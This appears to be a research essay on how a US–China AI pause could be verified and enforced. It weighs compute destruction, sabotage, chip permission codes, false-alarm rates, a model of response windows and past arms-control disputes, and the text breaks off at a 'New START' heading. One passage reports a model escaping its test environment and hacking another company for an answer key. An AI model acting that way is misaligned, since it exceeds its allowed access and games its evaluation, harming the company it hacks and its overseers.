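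Mutual destruction would also do little against a hidden site, and it would make the secret project more important. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives an estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing capacity. That is tiny compared with what the legal projects would have by 2033. But if everyone fell back on cold storage, with China's share at 8%, the hidden chips would add about a sixteenth to China's capacity.

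### Sabotage and military strikes in other proposals

The idea of deterring a race by attacking computers is older than MACD. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. The sabotage ranges from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They recommend that states tell each other beforehand how they would escalate, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

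Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty, codes or data centers in Mongolia, because it relies on large AI projects being easy to sabotage. It also lets a government start with limited sabotage, which makes the threat more credible than a threat to destroy everything. A government that would never risk its own economy over 2,000 hidden chips might well corrupt a training run on them.

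Covert sabotage is a poor signal, however. If a Chinese training run fails because of an American cyberattack, Beijing may blame a software fault and learn nothing about the consequences of cheating. If it traces the attack, it may regard the attack itself as an American violation. The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would reduce this confusion only if both sides could tell which step they were on.

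MAIM and MACD also share a problem with evidence, because no instrument gives a clear signal that a rival is close to superintelligence. *Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that nuclear deterrence benefits from radar stations that can detect a launch, and that each side knows the other has them. The essay compares judging a rival's AI progress to having a panel of quarrelsome experts agree on whether the missiles are in the air. Under a pause treaty, inspectors could at least look for a simpler fact, such as a training run above the limit, but MAIM by itself gives nobody a right to inspect.

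*Article XII*, from the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets conditions for such attacks, which it calls Protective Actions. A state may act on "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage a project, seize chips or bomb a facility. It must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the treaty's inspectors certify that the forbidden work has ended.

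The treaty forbids the other parties to retaliate against a measured action that meets these conditions. This rule has the same weakness as contrition, since a government that has complied will not see the bombing of its data center as a measured response. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action only after the damage is done.

The draft bases these threats on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. Countries that joined the treaty would have agreed to the rule in advance, which strengthens the legal case against them. *Article XII* also covers countries that never joined, and the case against them is much weaker.

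The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would, according to its overview, escalate in a similar order, starting with sanctions and visa bans and disrupting AI projects if needed. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. They could jointly pressure a smaller country, but if one of them struck the other, a council of two would probably deadlock over whether the strike was justified.

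### What a false alarm would cost

If a single alarm triggered mutual destruction, false alarms would cause it after ten quarters on average, the same time they take to end a pause under grim trigger. Each side would lose its data centers in addition to the 20 points it loses from the race.

No government would accept that, so the evidence threshold would have to be far stricter. Suppose the two sides want at most a 10% chance that either destroys the other's data centers by mistake in ten years. Each side can then have a false alarm rate of only about 0.13% per quarter. This requires a threshold close to the very strict one considered for grim trigger, with the same drawback that only 13% of cheating quarters would raise an alarm. Even then, if the prior probability of cheating is 5%, about one alarm in six would be false.

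Only better evidence can solve this problem. To combine that false alarm rate with a detection rate of 95%, the average scores of cheating and complying countries would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations apart instead of 1.9. The plan's real-time logs might achieve this separation for declared data centers, but nothing in the present evidence on detection comes close to it for hidden ones.

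The designs differ in how much they would destroy and in who would bear the loss:

| Response | What a false alarm costs | Who loses | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual compute destruction | The deal and every data center built under it | Both sides | Years of rebuilding and a new treaty |
| Step-by-step sabotage | Anything from a delayed lawful project to a whole data center | The accused, and the accuser if the accused retaliates | Repairs, if the two sides stop there |
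| Protective Action | The suspected site | The accused, if it obeys the ban on reprisals | Action ends when inspectors clear the site, but *Article XII* provides no compensation |
| Withheld permission codes | Computing time | The accused, and the accuser if the accused does the same | Sending the codes again |

During a pause, sabotage after a false alarm hits permitted work, perhaps a hospital's or a bank's AI service, because a complying country has no forbidden training run to disrupt. The accused country could then point to real damage even though it had complied.

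### Switching chips off instead of destroying them

The codes in the AI Futures Project's plan could do more than back up a military threat, because a country that stops sending them can start again. If AI computing contributes a fifth of a country's output, the country would lose about 0.16% of a year's output if all of it were switched off for three days. It would lose 40% if the computing were destroyed and took two years to rebuild. Roughly 240 mistaken three-day shutdowns would therefore do as much economic harm as one mistaken order to destroy.

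The threat is also easier to believe because carrying it out would do little harm to the country making it. China might not wreck its own economy over a suspicious American cluster, but it might well stop sending codes to that cluster for three days. A switch also fits the law of countermeasures better, since it uses no force and the country using it can reverse it.

A treaty could allow graduated responses by giving each data center its own codes. If the accused refused an inspection, the other side could shut down only the suspected site by withholding its codes. If the accused still kept inspectors out, the other side could shut down all its research data centers and leave those that serve customers running. The treaty would reserve physical destruction for chips that kept working without a code. Their continued operation would be unusually clear evidence of cheating, though engineers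 would first have to rule out a faulty lock.

How long a code stays valid determines how quickly the response takes effect. If China sends codes that last a month, an American violator can keep computing for up to a month after China stops sending them. Davidson estimates that this would be too long by 2033. Codes that last an hour would cut the delay to an hour at most, but a broken cable could then switch off a complying country's chips. Sending a new code every hour, each valid for a day, would allow time for repairs but would also let a violator keep computing for up to a day.

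A threat with milder consequences is easier to misuse. Kokotajlo wants the consequences to be severe so that governments won't use the threat in a trade dispute, and a three-day shutdown wouldn't deter them in the same way. The treaty could require any country that withholds codes to switch off the same percentage of its own chips. This would roughly preserve the balance between the two sides, so neither would gain a lead from a false accusation, but it would also make governments somewhat slower to act on a true alarm.

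Chip locks have technical limits too. Existing chips don't need codes from a foreign government to run, so both sides would have to modify or replace them. Chips at a hidden site would presumably have no lock at all. If a violator had learned to forge the codes, China could believe it had switched off a project that was still running.

### Letting machines decide

Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grows, the two governments could prevent hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers without a human decision when they detect a violation. The response would come within minutes, and a violator could no longer hope that the other side's leaders would be too afraid to act or would deliberate for a week.

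The same feature removes the chance to notice a mistake. American officials took eleven weeks to clear up the tremor near Novaya Zemlya, and an automated system would have acted on the first day's evidence. It would also make far more decisions than a quarterly review. If each side's system assessed the other's conduct once a day, the two would make 7,300 assessments in ten years. To keep the chance of a mistaken attack below 10% over that period, no more than about one assessment in 69,000 could wrongly trigger an attack.

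Requiring two systems to agree would help if their errors were independent. Each could then raise a false alarm once in about 260 judgments, and the chance of a mistaken attack in ten years would still be only 10%. But the systems would probably share some data or some blind spots. If just 1% of the first system's false alarms were also produced by the second for the same reason, that chance would rise to about 32%. A cheat could also look for inputs that made both systems miss a violation, and a third country that wanted to hurt both powers could look for inputs that made both systems report a violation that hadn't happened.

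Systems authorized to bomb data centers automatically would themselves be advanced AI, which the pause is meant to keep under control. 80,000 Hours recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked another company in search of an answer key. A government signing a pause would not have good reason to trust a more capable successor with the authority to bomb data centers. Automated bombing would also conflict with the agreement on human involvement that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

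Automating the switch is easier to defend. Suppose each side's system could withhold codes from research data centers for three days without human approval, and each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 daily judgments. Two complying countries would suffer about seven mistaken shutdowns in ten years, or a combined 22 days or so without research computing. During each shutdown, people would examine the evidence and decide whether to restore the codes, demand an inspection or go further. Meanwhile, the suspect's declared chips would be idle if the locks held.

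## How long a suspected violation can go unanswered

Switching off declared chips gives people time to investigate, but a program at a hidden site would keep advancing. The response window is how long a government has to respond before it loses its strategic position to such a program. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates the window's length and argues that it shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply.

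### How quickly a secret program catches up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower, and its starting numbers come from a publication by the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the United States four to eight months ahead of China. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the output of American models. Both estimates are based on judgment rather than measurement. Gan sets the lead at six months and the catch-up time at 12 months.

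The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower gets close, because less remains to copy. After that the follower depends on its own slower research, so a six-month lead takes longer than six months to erase. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the formula is:

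catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. With u at 3.9 and δ at 13.2%, the follower needs 12 months. In the full model, the follower's own research also speeds up, and a δ of 10.6% gives the same 12 months. In that case, diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

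While both sides keep the pause, neither improves its AI, so the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so research speed doubles every year. A secret program that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up. It needs 12 months if it starts with the pause, 8.61 months if it starts at month 12, and 5.74 months if it starts at month 24.

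To keep its lead, the leader has to meet this condition:

detection delay + restart delay < catch-up time

Scheduling the pause to end early enough can also keep the follower from overtaking the leader. A detection standard that is adequate on the first day can fail later. A leader that takes ten months to detect cheating can still respond in time at the start of the pause, but at month 12 the same delay would let the follower overtake it before it responds.

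### What deters and what the two sides will pay

Gan then asks how much monitoring a pause needs, using payoffs that differ from those in the running example. Each side gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from a secret advance that nobody answers, 1 from a race, and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. If the rival detects the cheating in time, it restarts and the cheat gets only the 1 point from a race. With p for the chance of timely detection, cheating and complying are equally attractive when:

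(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1 = 2.5, which gives p = 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%

A 32% chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter cheating. With a 12-month window, monitors have that chance even if they take 31 months on average to find a secret program. With a shorter window, they would have to find it faster.

Faster monitoring costs more, and neither government will spend more on it than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's baseline price, that buys monitors who take 18 months on average to find a secret program. They need a window of at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, to have a 32% chance of finding the program in time.

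| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Average time to a finding that deterrence requires (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

If the leader can restart at once, cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. A treaty can also extend cooperation to month 25.5 by committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, which makes the pause safer and so worth more to both sides.

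If deterrence at this level failed because a country's leaders misjudged the odds or one of its companies deceived them, the country's cheating would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% in a 12-month window would take six times as much monitoring, and each country would lose about 5.2 points as a result.

The running example's monitors are much better than the ones Gan's governments can afford. With a 60% chance of detecting a cheat each quarter, they would have a 97% chance of raising at least one alarm within a year. With monitoring that good, whatever the two governments did after the alarm would take up most of the window.

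### Rivals with similar resources

A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline price a pause could not begin. At half that price, a pause could begin because the critical window falls to 3.45 months.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. The outcome then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead requires as much progress as the first 12 months of full-speed development would bring, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If it requires only six months' worth, a pause can't begin.

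Given these results, selling China chips as a reward for pausing looks riskier, since each sale would shorten the time the United States had to respond to cheating. Forethought raises a related objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, under which China would nearly catch up in computing power and all algorithms would be public.

The leader might cheat too, and Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and a lead of 12 months' progress is decisive, cooperation again ends at month 12.4.

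### Whether the leader would restart

All of this depends on the leader restarting after it finds a violation. In Gan's baseline it would, because a race is worth 1 point to it and waiting only 0.6. If the leader restarts and survives the race, it has an even chance of strategic control, which is worth 4 points. Its chance of survival is 60%, so restarting adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 points. Extra development costs take away 0.6 points. The higher risk of catastrophe takes away another 0.2, since that risk is 40% when two countries race and 20% when only one advances.

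Those risks are much lower than in the scenario behind the rest of Gan's numbers, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. In that scenario, the 1.2 points shrink to 0.4, which is less than the development costs alone, and the leader would rather let its rival advance than race. No amount of monitoring can deter a rival that knows this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader would restart if its rival did. At the baseline price, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

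If a race carries a lower risk, of 28%, the leader would restart from the first day, but the two sides will spend hardly anything on monitoring because a pause is worth only slightly more to them than a race. Cooperation lasts 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

The threat to restart is weakest when a race is most dangerous, which is also when a pause is most valuable. The threat to destroy a violator's chips doesn't have this weakness. In the first six months of a pause, a leader that feared a race too much to restart could still withhold permission codes or cut off trade.

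### What the model leaves out

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The window's shrinkage depends less on those choices. When Gan assumes that full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, catch-up time still falls from 12 months to 5.8 over two years.

Gan also considers the leader's position lost once the follower overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but it then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. Even if the leader waits until the pause ends on schedule at month 36, the leader reaches top-expert-level AI first, at month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack.

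The catch-up times also assume that the follower runs its whole national program in secret. Inspectors would be watching the declared chips, so a real cheat would probably have far fewer. With a tenth of the country's chips and the same rate of diffusion, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 18 months at the start and 11 months at month 24. Good accounting of known chips therefore lengthens the window for a response, even if inspectors never find the hidden site.

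In the model, the only response is a full restart, and every finding of a violation is correct. The model therefore can't be used to compare graduated rules with all-or-nothing ones, or to measure the harm from false alarms. Gan expects that false findings could make cooperation harder.

If false alarms were possible, some findings of cheating would start a race between two countries that had both complied. That would make the pause worth less, so both countries would be more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring, and the critical window would get longer. More monitoring would no longer always help, because it would produce more false findings unless the evidence also improved.

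The leader would have to act while in doubt, too. With Gan's payoffs, restarting gains it 0.4 points if the rival is cheating and loses it 1.5 if the rival is not, so it should restart only if it is at least 79% sure the rival is cheating. In the running example, one alarm makes cheating 39% likely and two independent alarms make it 88% likely, so the leader should wait for a second alarm if it has time.

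A party that starts cheating just after a quarterly review at month 12 of the pause needs 8.61 months to catch up, which leaves time for two reviews. The chance that both raise an alarm is 36%, just above the 32% needed to deter cheating. If the party starts at month 24 instead, only one review happens before it catches up, so a rule that waits for a second alarm no longer deters cheating.

### Fitting a ladder into the window

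A graduated response takes time at every step. Suppose a treaty requires two months of consultation, then two months of inspection, then three months' notice before a party may resume development, for a total of seven months. At month 12, that leaves about 1.6 months to detect the violation beforehand and restart training afterward. At month 24, the follower would catch up before the notice period ended, even if the leader detected the violation on the first day.

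With quarterly reviews, the delay becomes too long sooner, after about month 7. The first alarm may come three months after the cheating begins, which brings the total delay to ten months.

Deterrence sets a stricter limit, because the monitors need enough time to have a good chance of finding a violation. At Gan's baseline price, detection alone takes 6.89 months of the catch-up time. That leaves 5.1 months for procedure and restart at the beginning of the pause, 1.7 months at month 12, and nothing after month 18.9. The seven-month ladder is already too long on the first day.

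Negotiators could shorten the steps or run them at the same time:

| Ladder | Total length (months) | Time left at the start (months) | At month 12 | At month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, two and three months, one after another | 7 | 5.0 | 1.6 | None |
| The same steps, all starting at once | 3 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Two weeks, two weeks and one month, one after another | 2 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
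| The short steps, all starting at once | 1 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 4.7 |

Running the steps in parallel means giving notice of leaving the pause on the day of the first query, then cancelling it if the inspection clears the suspect. Two complying countries would together set off about one false alarm every ten quarters, so every two or three years one of them would formally threaten to leave. Markets and legislatures might react badly to that, even though nobody had broken the treaty. Shorter steps avoid this problem but require the two sides to agree on inspectors, visas and rules of access before any dispute. At Kumchang-ri, where the United States and North Korea had agreed on none of this beforehand, it took nine months to get inspectors in.

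An interim freeze would shut down the suspected site while the procedure ran. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort at a monitored facility, because the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point and inspectors can check that it stays off. If the secret program is at that site, the investigation uses up none of the window. If the alarm is false, one data center loses a few weeks or months of work.

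Freezing only part of a program helps less. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds just 1.5 months to its catch-up time at the start. Even that slowdown requires idling about 44% of its chips, because research speed rises only with the square root of computing power.

The two sides could also stop the window from shrinking by capping the growth of computing power. Gan's equation gives these catch-up times, in months:

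| Growth of computing power | At the start | At month 12 | At month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Doubles every year | 13.3 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Stops at month 12 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Stops at the start | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

If growth stops on the first day, the seven-month ladder always leaves 8.1 months. That is longer than the critical window, so the slow procedure passes even the stricter test. If the two sides wait until month 24 to stop growth, catch-up time is only about 6.6 months, which is still too short for the ladder. The cap therefore has to be in the original treaty.

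Growth might be slower than Gan assumes even without a complete stop. Forethought quotes a supplement to *AI 2040* in which the world's computing power grows by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 per year from 2034 to 2040, a period that includes the pause. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan's cap-and-trade scheme for computing power, which limits growth to one doubling a year. At that rate, the seven-month ladder would still leave 2.4 months at month 24.

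A cap on chip production would probably be easier to verify than a ban on research. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three make the memory they need, and one makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. They think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today. But only two of the eight proposals they compare include such a cap.

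The main objection is that a cap takes computing power away from safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown under the plan, 50% after one that relies on harsh computing caps with no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the 50% figure applies to much cruder limits than a stop to new chips. A pause that leaves existing chips free for safety work would lose less of that research in exchange for a longer window.

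### Whether speed favors an all-or-nothing response

A short window seems to favor grim trigger or immediate destruction, because a rival could finish the race before a government had worked through a graduated response. After years of chip building, finishing might take only a week, which is too short for any of the graduated responses in the table. Forethought points out that a government that feared this would be tempted to start racing first.

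A response can be fast without being total. To respond in time, a government has to stop the cheat's progress or resume its own, and a freeze or a withheld code can stop progress within days. Faster detection also helps. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), near-real-time verification would leave a cheat perhaps a few hours to complete its decisive step. The paper argues that an agreement is most stable if it gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. Quick detection reduces that increase without making false alarms more destructive.

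The extra chips that help a cheat catch up sooner also speed up a country that restarts by mistake, which makes the mistake more harmful. Suppose the leader resumes full development at month 24 and takes eleven weeks to learn that the alarm was false, as in the Novaya Zemlya case. In Gan's model, the leader would by then have made as much progress as in the first eight and a half months of full-speed development without a pause.

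The less time leaders have, the more they will rely on machines to judge the evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI short of superintelligence might miss things that people grasp intuitively. The accused also needs time to understand what is happening. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider the likelihood that someone "doesn't get the word" a central danger of AI deterrence. A Chinese commander who had never heard of a treaty's automatic response might mistake it for the start of a war.

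An all-out response to a single alarm might lower the risk from covert projects, but it would probably make the deal more likely to break down. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* judges breakdown to be the bigger risk overall. It cites an estimate of about 50% that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades badly within ten years, and puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%.

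On balance, a short window is a good reason to make the first step quick and automatic, but a poor reason to make it irreversible. The exception is a hidden site that no freeze or code can reach. In that case, the accuser can only pressure the other government, restart its own development or attack, and it may have to choose before anyone can verify the alarm. Capping new chips and thoroughly counting existing ones would make this situation less likely, but only if both are done before the alarm.

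## How response rules fared in past agreements

Nobody has yet responded to cheating on an AI pause, but governments have responded to suspected violations of arms agreements since at least the 1930s. Five of these disputes are useful to compare because the accusers responded so differently. In 1938 the accusing governments loosened one limit by a fixed amount. In the 1980s the United States protested for years about a Soviet radar but stayed in the treaty, and in 2019 it left another treaty over a Russian missile. In 2023 the United States answered Russian violations of a third treaty roughly in kind. In 2025 three European governments restored all earlier UN sanctions on Iran at once.

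### Battleships and the escalator clause

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the negotiations two months earlier, so the limit did not bind it. The signatories therefore included an "escalator clause", Article 25 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. If a country outside the treaty authorized or built a ship above the limits, each signatory could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others how far it meant to go and why, consult them about keeping the departure small, and wait three months.

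In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of considerably more than 35,000 tons. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the British, German and French attachés guessed 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed 35,000. These men belonged to an informal attachés' club, and if they compared notes, their estimates may have been little better as evidence than a single report.

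On February 5 the three governments asked Japan about its plans and wrote that, without explicit assurances from Tokyo, the reports "must be deemed to be authentic" (quoted in a chronology on ibiblio). A week later Japan declined to give the information or discuss new limits, the British foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1938). It also objected that silence didn't prove it was building oversized ships. Officials in Washington took the reply as a direct challenge to a naval race, according to *Details Refused*, a newspaper report from that week on Papers Past.

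Japan's objection was logically sound, and by the same logic a refused inspection doesn't prove cheating on a pause. *Navy Strength*, in Papers Past, reports that Japanese naval circles later said a weaker navy needs secrecy.

In a telegram to London on March 8, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship above the limits. He preferred Article 26, which let a party change its building program for the year if circumstances changed. When he agreed to use Article 25, he proposed wording that gave Japan's silence as the reason. He wrote that Japan's refusal to respond left the signatories no alternative but to accept the reports.

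Hull also wanted no new upper limit. In the consultations that the clause required, the British argued that even a high limit was better than none. The French feared that without one, other European navies would build bigger ships of every kind. Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, passed these views on to Washington, and Hull accepted a limit of 45,000 tons, the lowest he would consider. He left the 16-inch gun limit unchanged. The signatories adopted the new limit on June 30, less than five months after they had questioned Japan. Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard.

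The suspicion was correct, but the estimates were much too low. Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020) recounts that Japan had laid the keel of the battleship Yamato on November 4, 1937. The finished ship displaced about 70,000 tons fully loaded, according to PBS's *Gigantic Hull*, and more than 60,000 by the treaty's measure, which left out fuel. American naval intelligence still put the class at 35,000 tons in October 1942 and did not settle on its true size until late in the war. Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain on the same day in June 1938. It had been building the Bismarck since 1936 and declared the ship at 35,000 tons, but it was about 6,000 tons over the old limit.

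The clause did nothing to stop Japan from building bigger ships. Japanese naval circles said that American escalation would force Japan to do so, but Yamato had already been under construction for months. The clause did let the signatories keep the rest of the treaty while responding to a suspicion they couldn't prove. The treaty lasted until the war. A State Department telegram records that Britain and several dominions suspended it in September 1939 because they were fighting Germany, and Hull (1939) suspended it for the United States on October 2.

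For an AI pause, a clause like this fits best when a third country starts training frontier models. Washington and Beijing could then raise their own limit together by a stated amount and keep the inspections. It fits less well when a country inside the pause cheats, because a higher limit for everyone would make some of the cheating legal, which is more or less what happened with the Bismarck.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

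The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union build early warning radars only along their borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, almost 3,000 miles from the coast it faced. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

The pictures left little doubt about where the radar stood and which way it pointed, but they couldn't show its purpose. American hardliners saw it as part of a plan to fight and survive a nuclear war. Michael Krepon, drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that a legal site in the far north would have meant brutal weather and no roads or power, so the defense ministry chose a cheaper site inland and invented a cover story. The radar's location was a real violation,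 but the hardliners were probably wrong about its purpose.

In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty (Reagan Library 1984). The next year he called for "appropriate and proportionate responses" to Soviet violations (Reagan Library 1985). The United States responded mostly outside the treaty. In May 1986 Reagan complained that the United States had kept its part of the bargain on strategic arms and the Soviet Union had not, and he announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty that both sides had said they would respect (Reagan Library 1986). His administration also adopted a looser reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed more testing of missile defenses. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig 2000) gives the US Senate most of the credit for defeating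 that reading. The Soviet Union answered the American accusations with similar ones.

Soviet officials privately knew that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty. One of them, Vitaly Katayev, conceded this in an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published. Another paper in the same collection sets out what Moscow might ask in return for giving up the radar. Moscow could stop work on it if the Americans did the same at their radars in Britain. As a last resort, it could dismantle the equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

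In 1987 Moscow let a group from Congress walk through the empty buildings of the Krasnoyarsk radar. In July 1988 it publicly made its last-resort offer, to dismantle the radar, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. Washington refused to give anything in return for the correction of a violation. That August a review conference on the ABM Treaty ended without agreement, and the United States said it might declare the radar a material breach, which would have given it grounds to withdraw.

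American officials disagreed about whether to do it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were opposed because the United States had no forbidden project it wanted to start, while the Soviet Union could build a national missile defense fairly quickly if the treaty ended. The Pentagon's civilian leaders and the CIA replied that the Soviets could soon install radar equipment in the buildings, and that they shouldn't benefit from breaking the law. Reagan put off the decision and ordered a study of possible responses.

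Reagan relied on Moscow's desire for a new strategic arms agreement. In December 1988 he told Congress that the United States could not conclude one until the Krasnoyarsk radar was gone (Reagan Library, 1988). *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 memo by the American officials Nitze and Timbie, had already set two tests for what counted as "gone". The site had to lose its ability to give early warning, and rebuilding it had to take as long as the negotiators of 1972 had expected. Both antennas and the buildings that held them therefore had to come down, but the power supply and other support structures might stay. An AI treaty could apply the same two tests to an illegal data center by asking whether it can still train a model and how long its owner would need to start again.

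Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to remove the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station was an open violation (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition started in May 1990 (The Washington Post, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). The United States and the Soviet Union signed their strategic arms treaty, START I, in 1991, and the ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 over an unrelated matter.

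*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (Bush, 1991) credited the American demand for strict compliance. That probably helped, but so did a new Soviet leader who badly wanted an arms treaty and was changing much else in Soviet foreign policy. American protests had achieved very little before he came to power.

The United States could safely wait because a radar is one of the slowest parts of a missile defense to build, and this one never worked. A side that cheated on an AI pause, however, would gain for as long as it cheated. In the running example, a side that cheated for six years and faced only protests would get a discounted 46 points, compared with 30 for keeping the pause forever.

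### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. American officials had raised the matter privately the year before.

The evidence seems to have been good, but for years outsiders couldn't judge it. The United States did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, and the director of national intelligence did not explain the alleged deception until November 2018. He said Russia had tested the missile to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles not meant for use on land, and then to a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Russia put the missile's range at 480 kilometers, just under the limit, and accused the United States of violations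 too, including launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

A few days after the 2014 accusation, *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (Acton 2014) proposed a response that would leave the treaty intact. The United States was developing tethered airships with radar that could spot low-flying cruise missiles. Acton wanted Washington to announce that it would test them in Eastern Europe unless Russia corrected the violation within a set period, such as six months. If Russia went on to deploy the missile, the United States could keep the airships there and add more interceptors.

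Acton was trying to make the violation less useful to Russia, whereas most response rules are meant to punish violations. Halving the gain from cheating also halves the penalty needed to deter it. A defensive response also does little harm if the alarm is false. If Russia had been innocent, Poland would have had some radar it didn't need. In an AI pause, the nearest equivalent might be to protect power grids and weapons laboratories against the attacks that a secretly trained model would make possible, though this would probably reduce only some of the gains from cheating.

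Acton also argued against leaving, saying that the United States didn't need the weapons the treaty banned because it already had similar cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. He also argued that an American exit would help Russia, which had complained about the treaty for a decade but didn't want the blame for ending it.

The airships never went to Europe. The program ended after one broke loose in Maryland in 2015 and dragged its cable into Pennsylvania. The United States mostly relied on talks with Russia until December 2017, when it put trade restrictions on two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. The treaty allowed such research but not flight tests. By then Russia had started to deploy its missile. In February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice. It left on August 2 and tested a formerly banned missile sixteen days later.

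During those six months, Valdai Club's *Five Ways to Counter INF Violations* (2019) found a problem with each of NATO's remaining options. Several allies were unlikely to agree to more sanctions, and sanctions over Ukraine had not changed Russian policy. Missile defenses could protect a few bases but not whole countries, and Russia might build more missiles to get past them. That is a serious objection to Acton's plan, though it was perhaps weaker in 2014, before Russia had deployed anything. In a crisis, Moscow might mistake visiting American bombers for the start of an attack. It also couldn't tell whether a cruise missile fired from a ship was conventional or nuclear. Matching Russia's missiles would have revived an old dispute within the alliance.

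Washington tried small steps and then withdrawal from the INF Treaty, and neither made Russia comply. The small steps came more than three years after the accusation and did Moscow little harm. Withdrawal didn't punish the Russian government, which disliked the treaty. Krepon offers as speculation that the Russian general staff wanted back what Gorbachev had given up, and that the American exit let Moscow shift some of the blame to Washington. Washington also had its own reason to leave, since the treaty didn't restrict China.

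### New START

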